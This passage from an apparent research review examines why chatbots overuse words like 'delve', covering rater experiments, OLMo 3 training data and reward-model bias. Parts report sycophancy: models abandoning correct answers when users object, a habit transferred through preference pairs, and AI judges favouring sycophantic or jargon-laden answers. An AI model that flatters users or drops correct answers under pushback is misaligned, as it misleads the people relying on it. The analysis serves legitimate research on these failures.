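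| Version | Lost during SFT | Lost during DPO | Change during reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% | 4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | 38% | 23% | −5% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Both versions kept about a third of that variety but lost the rest at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues connect this difference with the training data. Think was trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from more varied sources. Part of the loss is harmless, because post-training removes wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers.

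Variety in wording stayed stable or increased even as the answers became more alike in meaning. For short stories, Think's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A fall in "diversity" is therefore poor evidence that a model has started to repeat marker words. A model that replaces plain words with "intricate", "nuanced" and "multifaceted" may even score higher for variety in wording.

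The source of Instruct's fine-tuning examples may be the most useful detail for tracing marker words. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples and drew on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If the GPT-3.5 answers overuse "delves" as much as ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts did, OLMo could learn this overuse directly from them. Instruct also began from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, so comparing only the base model with the fine-tuned Instruct measures two rounds of imitation together.

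### Preference data without human raters

OLMo 3's preference data provide a good test of the dialect and rater-preference explanations, because no human rater seems to have chosen between the answers. According to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the Instruct version used about 260,000 pairs:

- In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote the preferred answer, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This is the method of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which nobody compares the two answers.
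- In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the winner and the loser from a pool of 23 open models.
- The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer synthetic conversations.

If "underscore" becomes more common when OLMo 3 trains on the Qwen pairs, the increase would have to come from a difference between the two Qwen models' answers. There were no raters, so neither raters' English nor their liking for the word could be the direct cause.

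Human preferences could still be an indirect cause. Qwen3-32B may have learned its vocabulary from its own annotators or from other chatbots, and GPT-4.1 may judge answers by standards learned from OpenAI's raters. A Nigerian annotator's usage could in principle reach OLMo this way, though at least one other model would have to learn it first. The test can therefore show that a stage can add a habit without human raters, but it can't rule out that people helped create the habit.

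Blank and colleagues showed that a habit can pass between models in this way. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. After a model answered a factual question correctly, the user objected, and the researchers recorded how often the model switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

The preference data contained no overt examples of sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of them. But the Qwen pairs favoured answers from Qwen3-32B over those from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on the Qwen pairs alone, its sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels to favour the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The text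 was the same in both cases, so the result must depend on which model's answers the training favoured.

The mathematics of DPO explains why. Training on these pairs teaches the model to tell the larger model's answers from the smaller one's, and the score that does this best is:

implied reward = ln(*p*<sub>large</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>small</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>large</sub> and *p*<sub>small</sub> are the probabilities that the larger and the smaller model would write a given answer. The same reasoning should apply to vocabulary. Suppose that 30% of the larger model's answers contain "crucial" and 20% of the smaller model's do. Other things being equal, the word then adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to an answer's implied reward, and DPO makes it more common. DPO should leave the word's frequency unchanged if both models use it equally often, and make it rarer if the smaller model uses it more.

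DPO could thus make some marker words more common and others less common in the same model, depending on which two models wrote the pairs. That might be why "serendipity" became less common in OLMo 3.1 after DPO, but Parikh did not test this. Blank and colleagues did not count words either, but they found that ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers seems to matter more than imitation of the preferred ones.

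The choice of data also matters for Tülu 3. Its original preference pairs, which GPT-4o had judged, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen models answer the same prompts instead, DPO more than doubled sycophancy. If vocabulary behaves similarly, there is no general rule for which stage adds marker words, because the same stage could add them in one model and remove them in another.

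Researchers could count words directly and fairly easily by giving Juzek and Ward's half-abstracts to each OLMo 3 checkpoint and collecting about two million words from each. A word used 20 times per million would then appear about 40 times, enough to notice if the next stage doubled its frequency. If its frequency rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, they could search the public examples to see which model had written it. If the rise came during DPO, they could compare the word's frequency in the preferred and rejected answers, then retrain on the Qwen pairs and the GPT-4.1 pairs separately, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy.

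OLMo 3 also has a version called RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues found that it kept 93% of the base model's variety in meaning. If RL-Zero used "nuanced" about as rarely as the base model while Instruct used it far more often, the likely source would be the example answers or preference pairs. Neither would be needed to explain the overuse if RL-Zero overused the word too.

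## Experiments that ask people to choose between texts

Researchers can test whether the people who judge a model's answers like marker words by showing people two versions of a text, one with more of these words than the other, and asking which they prefer. This is more direct than comparing versions of the model, which can show when it starts to overuse a word but not whether people like the word. Juzek and Ward have run two such experiments, the first with raters in India and the second mainly with raters in Africa.

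### Indian raters and "delve"

For the first experiment, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite short PubMed abstracts from 2020 in two ways. One prompt asked for four words picked at random from their list of 21 marker words, and a script repeated the request until at least three of the 21 appeared. The other prompt told ChatGPT to avoid all 21, along with 21 similar words. More than half of the abstracts written with marker words had "delve" in the first sentence. The researchers limited such abstracts to 15 of the 30 pairs they used so that participants wouldn't guess the purpose of the study.

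AI companies publish little about their raters, so Juzek and Ward used the research platform Prolific to recruit 201 people in India as stand-ins. Each person saw five of the pairs, mixed with ten distractor pairs in which neither version was supposed to contain marker words. After removing careless and implausibly fast responses, the researchers had 607 ratings of the marker-word pairs and 1,215 of the distractors.

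Participants chose the plain abstracts slightly more often than the ones rich in overused words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). In an exploratory analysis, Juzek and Ward found that participants chose the plain version about 58% of the time when the other version opened with "delve" (p = 0.023), and about 48% of the time otherwise (p = 0.651).

Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had become wary of "delve". People who take part in online studies tend to be young and interested in technology, so they may have known that the word was associated with chatbots. If so, the result reveals little about how ChatGPT came to overuse the word, because raters had no reason to distrust it before the chatbot's release.

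The researchers also admit a flaw in their materials. ChatGPT had to fit the words in whether or not they suited the subject, and adding "surpasses" to an abstract in which nothing exceeds anything else makes the abstract worse. One of the abstracts containing these words, about blood pressure after spinal injuries, claims that its findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending the relationship". A rater might reject that sentence because it is clumsy, without disliking any of the words in it.

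The two groups of pairs are also less distinct than they seem. In one of the pairs without a "delve" opening, the abstract with more chatbot words ends by recommending a tool for "delving into the intricate mechanisms" of a bacterial signal. The plain version of the spinal-injury abstract contains "crucial" and "emphasize". The experiment therefore compared texts with more and fewer chatbot words, and it tested the effect of "delve" only in the first sentence.

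The study also collected only 607 ratings. With a sample that size, chance alone would typically move the overall result by about two percentage points, so the experiment would usually have missed a preference of two or three points. Juzek and Ward expected any preference to be subtle and called for a larger study.

### Raters from Africa and Southeast Asia

In the second experiment, Juzek and Ward relied on natural variation between generated texts instead of inserting words. GPT-4o reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and Llama 3.2 Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords, so that some versions would contain more of the words Llama overuses than others. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 marker words from the first study, because of the backlash against "delve". This left 8,710 of the 25,000 versions.

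They scored these versions using the words that became more common between Llama 3.2's base and Instruct versions. Each word's score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000:

score of a word = (rate in Instruct − rate in Base) ÷ rate in Base × 100 ÷ 1,000

The score of an abstract is the sum of the scores of its words. "Revolutionize" became 1,160% more common, so each use adds 1.16, while "of" became 2% more common and adds 0.002. For each set of keywords, Juzek and Ward paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 length-matched pairs with the largest gaps in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

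A single word can make up most of this score. Each use of "nuanced" adds 8.3, more than the average total for a word-rich abstract. "Radar" adds 2.6, although raters are unlikely to care whether an abstract mentions radar. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that such words add noise, which would make a real preference harder to detect.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each person was asked to judge 20 pairs of texts, with the two versions placed left and right at random. The researchers excluded 187 people (46.8%), 11 for completing too few items, 158 for failing the attention checks and 18 for repeatedly answering too fast. The remaining 213 people supplied 4,039 ratings.

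These exclusions are normal for online studies, but they may have removed the hurried raters who, in Juzek and Ward's view, take certain words as a sign of quality. The speed limit still allowed some skimming, because it was only 40% of an estimated minimum reading time of 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character. For a pair with 1,500 characters, the minimum would be about 38 seconds and the limit about 15 seconds. But the remaining participants had also passed the attention checks, so they may have read more carefully than many annotators do at work.

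Participants chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the preference is real, it is slight, though training could enlarge it.

Juzek and Ward conclude that raters favour the words known from earlier research on chatbots, but their experiment can't support this for most of those words. Their list of the words has 32 entries, and they had removed every version containing "delve", "intricate", "underscores" or any of 18 others. The remaining 11, such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "invaluable", could still appear. So no one has tested whether African raters favour "delve", and the Indian raters who saw the word at the start of an abstract tended to choose the other version.

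### Is 52.4% different from chance?

Juzek and Ward used a chi-square test to compare their result with the 50% expected by chance. The test gave a value of 9.4 (p < 0.01), which would normally be strong evidence, but it assumes that the 4,039 ratings are independent. Each person supplied about 19 of them, and each pair of texts received about 135. If the version with more of the overused words explains its subject more clearly, many people will choose it for that reason, and the test will count each choice as separate evidence that people prefer those words.

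The researchers also fitted a regression that was meant to allow for differences between people and between pairs. It estimated the share as 0.524, with a *z* of 33.2 and p < 0.001. This looks overwhelming, but *z* is the estimate divided by its standard error, so it measures the distance from zero. A large value shows only that participants chose the word-rich version more often than never. Testing for a preference requires a comparison with 0.5, which Juzek and Ward don't report. Their figures are enough to calculate it:

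standard error = 0.524 ÷ 33.2 ≈ 0.016

distance from chance = (0.524 − 0.5) ÷ 0.016 ≈ 1.5 standard errors

| Method | Standard error | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, all ratings independent | 0.8 points | 3.1 standard errors |
| Regression, recalculated against 50% | 1.6 points | 1.5 standard errors |

The recalculation relies on Juzek and Ward's rounded figures, and they did not publish it themselves. It implies that a difference this large would appear about 13% of the time if raters had no preference. The plausible range for the true share is about 49% to 55.5%, which includes both no preference (50%) and a preference twice as large as the estimated one.

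Most of this uncertainty comes from differences between the pairs. The reported variance between pairs is 0.006, so the share of people choosing the word-rich version in a given pair typically differed from the average by about eight percentage points. With only 30 pairs, that variation leaves an uncertainty of about 1.4 points, however many people rate them. Adding pairs to a repeat of the experiment would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding raters.

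Even the standard error of 0.016 may be too small. The regression gives a variance of 0.104 between participants, which would mean that individuals' rates of choosing the word-rich version typically differed from the average by 32 percentage points. In that case, the standard error would be about 0.027 and the result would be within one standard error of chance. Differences that large seem unlikely, so the variance estimate may reflect how the researchers set up the model. Reanalysing the individual ratings would settle the question.

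Participants chose the word-rich version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Those percentages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs had the word. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seems to have done. The pairs with "nuanced" also had much larger gaps in score. If more favoured words made a text more attractive, the preference should have been strongest in those pairs, but participants leaned the other way.

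The evidence for a preference looks stronger without "nuanced". By a rough calculation that allows for variation between pairs, 54.5% is about two and a half standard errors above chance. But Juzek and Ward decided to analyse that word separately only after noticing the pattern. Dropping the cases that count against a hypothesis usually makes the remaining ones look stronger, so a new experiment should test the preference with new pairs.

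Differences other than vocabulary could also have influenced the choices. Llama generated about 170 usable versions for each set of keywords, and the highest-scoring one may also have had smoother sentences or bolder claims. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern of such differences, though they can't rule it out. Replacing single words in an otherwise identical text would give better control, but it might also make the words more noticeable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of reward models, raises this possibility about texts altered to isolate a single feature.

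### Why the experiments can't separate dialect from task

Even if participants do prefer abstracts rich in words such as "delve", the preference could come from their own dialect of English or from having to judge unfamiliar text quickly. Only the dialect explanation predicts a weaker preference among raters in Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward recruited nobody from the Global North, so neither experiment could test this prediction.

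Comparing the two experiments doesn't help, because the Indian and African raters saw different texts, written by different models and containing different marker words. Any of these differences could explain why their results differ. The second sample is also too lopsided to compare its two regions. If exclusions affected both regions equally, only about 21 participants from Southeast Asia remained.

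Age is another possible explanation, since the participants in both experiments were about 30 on average. Most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so Juzek and Ward suggest that younger raters may be passing on their generation's vocabulary. If so, the overuse would partly be ordinary language change happening faster.

A study comparing two regions would need roughly 6,800 ratings from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 52.4% and 50%, even if all the ratings were independent. That is about 360 participants per region after exclusions. Both groups should judge the same pairs, so that differences in the quality of the writing affect both equally. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

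The word-rich texts should also include "delve". If Nigerian raters favoured it and British raters didn't, the dialect explanation would gain its first experimental support. But many people now associate "delve" with chatbots, so researchers can no longer recruit raters as unaware of that association as those of 2022 were.

### Style and correctness

A chatbot wrote both versions of every abstract in these experiments. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* compares chatbot text with human prose. Twenty researchers in natural language processing read 200 passages from published papers alongside versions that GPT-3.5 had been asked to improve, and two of them judged each pair. In the average scores below, 0 means no preference and 2 means a strong preference for the chatbot's version.

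| Quality judged | Average preference for GPT-3.5's version |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 |
| Excitement | 0.25 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 |

The score for trustworthiness could be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant. Yet the five participants the researchers interviewed afterwards generally spoke negatively about chatbots' writing. Most had guessed which version came from the chatbot, but without much confidence. People's stated opinions of chatbot prose may therefore be a poor guide to which text they choose when they can't be sure who wrote it.

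These participants were experts reading about their own field, so it seems people can like chatbot prose even when they know the subject and aren't hurried. But GPT-3.5 had changed the grammar and sentence structure as well as the vocabulary, and the pairs came from those that differed most in style and meaning. Many of the prompts also asked GPT-3.5 to make the text clearer, so the preference for clarity may show only that it followed them.

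Earlier work on careless judging supports Juzek and Ward's idea that words serve as a sign of quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* argues that annotators look for shortcuts and are therefore more likely to rely on superficial properties such as fluency. For example, an annotator might judge an answer about tax law by whether it sounds professional, which takes seconds, instead of spending ten minutes checking it.

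Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared the judgments of crowd workers, experts and two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They used Elo ratings, which rise when a type of answer wins a comparison and fall when it loses. Based on GPT-4's judgments, answers labelled "Several Minor Factual Errors" scored 1206, while those labelled "Correct + Short" scored 1096. That gap means the flawed answers would win about 65% of direct comparisons. GPT-4 sometimes preferred answers with major errors even after detecting the errors.

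The human ratings stayed closer to the starting value of 1000 because both crowd workers and experts were indecisive. The crowd workers gave similar ratings to models with different amounts of factual error, which suggests that they checked facts poorly or not at all, while the experts were more diligent. These results show that crowd workers can overlook substance, but not that they reward elaborate vocabulary. The difference in ratings between short answers and flawed ones may also partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

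Style can also influence votes on public comparison sites such as Arena. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on a similar site run by the French government, warns that style can bias votes and is hard to separate from genuine preference when people ask open-ended questions. Speed may also matter, because a faster answer can seem more fluent or reliable. These voters are ordinary users who choose their own questions, so style can affect judgments outside paid annotation too. But the warning concerns style in general, and a vote doesn't record whether a word, a heading or the tone decided it.

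### A taste for familiar text

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people might prefer familiar writing. Repeated exposure makes things more likeable, text that is easy to process seems truer and better, and people are less critical of information that fits what they expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these tendencies make annotators favour conventional answers, and call the effect typicality bias. They use it to explain mode collapse, in which a chatbot gives nearly the same answer every time, such as the same coffee joke in response to five identical requests.

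They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model assigns to it. Their model of a rater's judgment is:

reward = true usefulness + *α* × log(probability under the base model) + noise

If *α* is above zero, raters favour the more predictable of two equally useful answers. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates *α* using HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more predictable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating.

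More predictable answers were more likely to win, with an *α* of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less predictable. The effect in Juzek and Ward's second experiment was much smaller, at 2.4 points, though the two figures measure different things. A separate analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness, gave *α* values between 0.46 and 0.49.

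Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text chosen to be improbable is often defective, and that making a model's word choices more random increases incoherence more than novelty. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text could therefore be a reasonable dislike of muddled text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether base models assign a higher probability to the answers that won in four preference datasets. Agreement ranged from about 52% to 62%, but this test didn't hold correctness constant. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, where agreement was 57.5% to 60%. If these figures measure a preference for predictable text, GPT-4's judgments show it too.

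At first sight, typicality bias predicts the opposite of the overuse of "delve". Under the usual mathematics of preference tuning, the bias raises each answer's original probability to a power *γ* greater than 1:

new probability ∝ (original probability)<sup>*γ*</sup> × a factor for true usefulness

Suppose a base model continues "This study" with "examines" 60% of the time, "explores" 30% and "delves into" 10%, and all three are equally useful. If *γ* is 2, "examines" rises to about 78%, while "explores" falls to about 20% and "delves into" to about 2%. In Llama 3.2, by contrast, post-training made "nuanced" more common.

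Other work tends to overlook this difficulty. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a definition of "slop" as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more frequent in chatbot output than in human text, then names typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse. The bias could well explain why a chatbot returns to one safe plot or joke, but it doesn't obviously explain phrasing that people rarely use. Models don't always lose variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that they can also be more varied than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

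One way to reconcile a taste for familiar text with unusual words is to treat typicality as a property of the whole answer, which can be predictable and still contain a rare word. "Pivotal" is uncommon in English as a whole but unsurprising in "plays a pivotal role". Raters who like that stock phrase would make "pivotal" more common in chatbots' answers even if they had no taste for rare words. This explanation works best for words in set phrases and less well for "delves", which usually has a plainer alternative.

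Readers can also be familiar with a word that writers seldom use. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* finds that chatbot-polished passages contain longer words that people learn later in life, but also many words that most people know. "Delve" and "intricate" plausibly fit that description. They might sound educated to a rater but still be easy to understand, unlike an obscure word. A base model's probabilities wouldn't capture this familiarity, because they reflect how often people write a word in a given context.

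Annotators' work may create a third kind of familiarity. Someone who reads chatbot answers all day sees marker words far more often than other people, and repeated exposure could make the words seem normal and even pleasant. It could equally make them irritating, as may have happened with "delve". The base models used to measure typicality have a related problem. Developers trained them after chatbot text had begun to spread across the web, so they may already treat some of the chatbots' habits as typical.

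Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs are public, so researchers could test typicality bias on them without recruiting anyone. They would run both versions of each abstract through a base model trained before ChatGPT's release and measure which version was more predictable under that model. If the versions with more of the overused words were usually less predictable, typicality bias would predict a preference for the plain versions, and any preference for the overused words would need another explanation.

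## Tests of reward models, and how optimisation enlarges a small preference

The raters in Juzek and Ward's second experiment chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, a preference so small that it may be due to chance. Llama 3.2's post-training made the verb "underscore" 29 times as common. If the reward explanation is right, either optimisation enlarged a small preference like the raters', or the reward model favoured the words more than people do. Mathematics can show how optimisation could enlarge a preference, but researchers would have to test reward models to find out whether they favour the words more than people do.

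### From a share of choices to a change in odds

Let *r* be the reward model's score for an answer. A rule called the Bradley-Terry model, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* sets out, converts the difference between two scores into the probability *p* that raters choose answer A over answer B:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Turning the formula round gives the difference in score, or reward gap, that corresponds to a given share of choices:

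reward gap = *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

For *p* = 0.524, the gap is ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or 0.096.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to raise the average score of its answers minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT version. The penalty is a number *β* multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the chatbot writes. A smaller *β* means a smaller penalty for the same departure from the SFT version.

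Training reaches its optimum when moving a little more probability from B to A would add exactly as much penalty as reward:

*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = *β* × [ln(new<sub>A</sub> ÷ old<sub>A</sub>) − ln(new<sub>B</sub> ÷ old<sub>B</sub>)]

Dividing by *β* and taking exponentials shows what happens to the odds:

new odds of A against B = old odds × *e*<sup>reward gap ÷ *β*</sup>

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. The table shows the formula's output for the 52.4% result and for both ends of its plausible range, about 49% and 55.5%.

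| Share choosing the word-rich text | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by, at *β* = 0.1 | At *β* = 0.05 | At *β* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | −0.040 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 122 |
| 55.5% | 0.221 | 9.1 | 83 | 63,000 |

Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a prompt and writes the word-rich one 1% of the time. With a 52.4% preference for that answer, its share would rise to 2.6% at a *β* of 0.1, 6.5% at 0.05 and 55% at 0.02. A preference too small to notice could therefore, in principle, produce a conspicuous habit. The exponent also magnifies uncertainty about the preference. If the true preference is 49%, the same training makes the word-rich answer rarer.

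The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 52.4% preference exactly. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and could easily end up with a score gap of zero or 0.3. The calculation also assumes that developers use the scores without rescaling them. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving *β*, so a published *β* means little without the scale of the scores.

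The third assumption is that training continues to its optimum, which real training may not reach. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a *β* of 0.1 for DPO and initially 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. At 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds by about 15,000. A chatbot that reached that point would hardly ever write the plain answer, so the formula is better used to show which way training pushes a chatbot, and how strongly it could, than to forecast what the chatbot will write.

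### Why a preference for a text is not a preference for a word

Juzek and Ward's raters compared whole abstracts, which differed in many words at once. If six overused words separate the two versions and contribute equally to the reward gap, each adds 0.016 to the reward. The odds of using any one of them then rise 1.2-fold at a *β* of 0.1 and 2.2-fold at 0.02, compared with 2.6-fold and 122-fold if a single word accounts for the whole gap. If the raters chose the version with more overused words because its sentences were smoother, the words themselves would add nothing to the reward.

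Raters' preferences between texts can be a poor guide to how training will change the use of a single word, as "nuanced" shows. Raters chose the word-rich version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". If that reflected a preference about the word itself, the gap would be −0.136, and training with a *β* of 0.1 should cut the odds of using it to about a quarter. Llama 3.2's post-training instead made it more than 80 times as common. Either Llama's training data favoured the word although these raters did not, or Llama learned it from example answers, or the raters were reacting to something else in those abstracts.

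A reward model can also reward a word more than raters did if the word often appears in the answers they preferred. Auditors of reward models therefore have to change one feature of a text and keep the rest the same.

### Pairs that differ in one feature of style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five features in this way: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it exaggerated the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. In one example of added jargon, a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

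Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were English speakers in the United States and Britain for every feature except vagueness, which had a separate study. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data from the developer Skywork, scored the same pairs.

The reward models scored the list-formatted version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, their scores went against the human majority's preference in 39.4% of pairs. This rate was lowest for lists, at roughly 15%, because people liked lists too, and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

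Jargon is the closest of the five to marker words, though "delve" and "intricate" are not technical terms. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This imbalance is small and similar in size to the one Juzek and Ward measured. The researchers argue that reward models turn such imbalances into much stronger preferences.

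Win counts can't establish this, because they ignore the size of the gap. Suppose people would choose the jargon version 52.4% of the time on every question. A reward model that had learned this perfectly would score the jargon version slightly higher every time, so that version would win 100% of the comparisons. A majority of three raters would pick it on only about 54% of the questions. The model would disagree with the majority on the other 46%, even though it had made no mistake.

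The direction of the preferences is stronger evidence. Across the five features, the correlation between an answer having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. A model that had learned these people's tastes would not lean the opposite way, but the models were trained on other people's judgments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also raises the possibility that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable, which may put people off jargon they would accept in an ordinary answer.

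The researchers then tried to remove the preferences by exaggerating a feature in answers that had already lost and training the reward models to score them below the winners. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, while their performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The models could apparently identify good answers without relying on jargon. For lists and sycophancy, where the models' preferences had been no stronger than people's, disagreement rose by about four points. A developer could use the same method on "delve", but would first need to know whether raters like it.

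When acting as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version of a response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. When such a model replaces human raters, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3, an eager tone could spread even if no person prefers it.

### How few examples it takes

A few hundred comparisons can be enough to give a reward model a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 judged answers from several models, and removed every pair containing the formatting they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list beat the same answer without that formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the formatting.

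| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is no more than about 100 of them. But the formatted answer won in every added pair, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted those pairs. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a feature wins 52% of many thousands of comparisons.

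A reward model could learn to favour a rare word even if no rater cared about it. If "delves" appears in only a few hundred comparisons, and one strong model wrote most of the answers that contain it, those answers will win nearly every time. Rarity also makes such a preference hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues tried to score quality separately from formatting, and found the method unstable for bold text, which appears in fewer than 2% of answers but is still more common than most marker words.

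Even when the preference data contained no bold text, the reward model scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time. Deleting every comparison that contains "delve" might likewise leave the reward model with some preference for the word, perhaps because the model starts from a chatbot that already overuses it or because it extends a preference for similar features.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues used four of their reward models to train Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO. All four chatbots used more bold text and lists than the original, including the one whose reward model had been trained without examples of either. In a second set of runs, they compared ordinary DPO, which uses one fixed batch of answers, with methods that repeatedly score the chatbot's newest answers. The repeated methods increased the formatting further. After one round with 20,000 prompts, these methods produced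 about as much of it as ordinary DPO did with 60,000.

That is good evidence that optimisation enlarges preferences about style, but formatting is easier to add than particular words. A chatbot can put almost any answer into a list, while it can use "surpasses" only when one thing exceeds another.

Zhang and colleagues also counted exclamation marks, which are part of the eager tone. In Arena votes, 18.5% of winning answers contained one, compared with 15.8% of losing answers. When two answers differed only in exclamation marks, reward models and similar judges chose the version with them between 28.5% and 80.5% of the time, depending on the judge. Two developers could therefore train on similar human preferences and get chatbots that differ in how eager they sound.

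### Scores for single words

Reward models also disagree about single words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including pieces of words and computer code.

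Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One put "freedom" first, while the other ranked "love" and "wonder" highly. The second also scored "felicity" above "bliss" and gave a high rank to "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A reward model can evidently give a high score to a word that people hardly ever use, and a chatbot trained with it could learn to overuse that word.

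In general, though, more common words received higher scores. This was true of eight of the ten models when the researchers asked for the "greatest" thing, and of all ten when they asked for the "best". Part of the reason is that cheerful words are common. After adjusting for emotional tone, Christian and colleagues still found the pattern in five models for "greatest", but in only two for "best". They suspect that the scores partly reflect the base model's knowledge of word frequency. That would work against "delves", much as typicality bias would.

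A one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever is very different from an abstract. "Intricate" would be a strange answer to that question, and its score there would be weak evidence of its effect in a sentence.

### A test with the phrase "rather than"

The most direct recent test concerns the phrase "rather than", which appears about seven times as often in papers on language technology from 2026 as in those from 2019. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) took 424 sentences containing the phrase and made two altered versions of each, one without the "rather than" clause and one with that clause replaced by another of the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models scored all three versions as replies to a user who had supplied the previous sentence and asked for the next.

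Every model gave the original a higher average score than the version with the clause deleted. Between 54% and 70% of that advantage came from having more text, since adding the replacement clause raised scores by that much too. The original still scored higher than the replacement, by 0.26 to 1.13 points on average, and differences in emotional tone did not explain the advantage. But each sentence had only one replacement clause, so the models may have favoured the original clause for its content and not for its "rather than".

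People also seem to favour "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed two versions of HelpSteer in which people chose between answers. After adjusting for length, an answer containing the phrase had 1.37 times the odds of being chosen in one version and 1.24 times in the other. The Bradley-Terry formula puts these human choices and the reward models' scores on the same scale.

| Source of the preference | Reward gap | Equivalent share of choices |
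|---|---|---|
| Raters, HelpSteer3 | 0.22 | 55% |
| Raters, HelpSteer2 | 0.31 | 58% |
| Reward model, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.26 | 56% |
| Reward model, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.29 | 57% |
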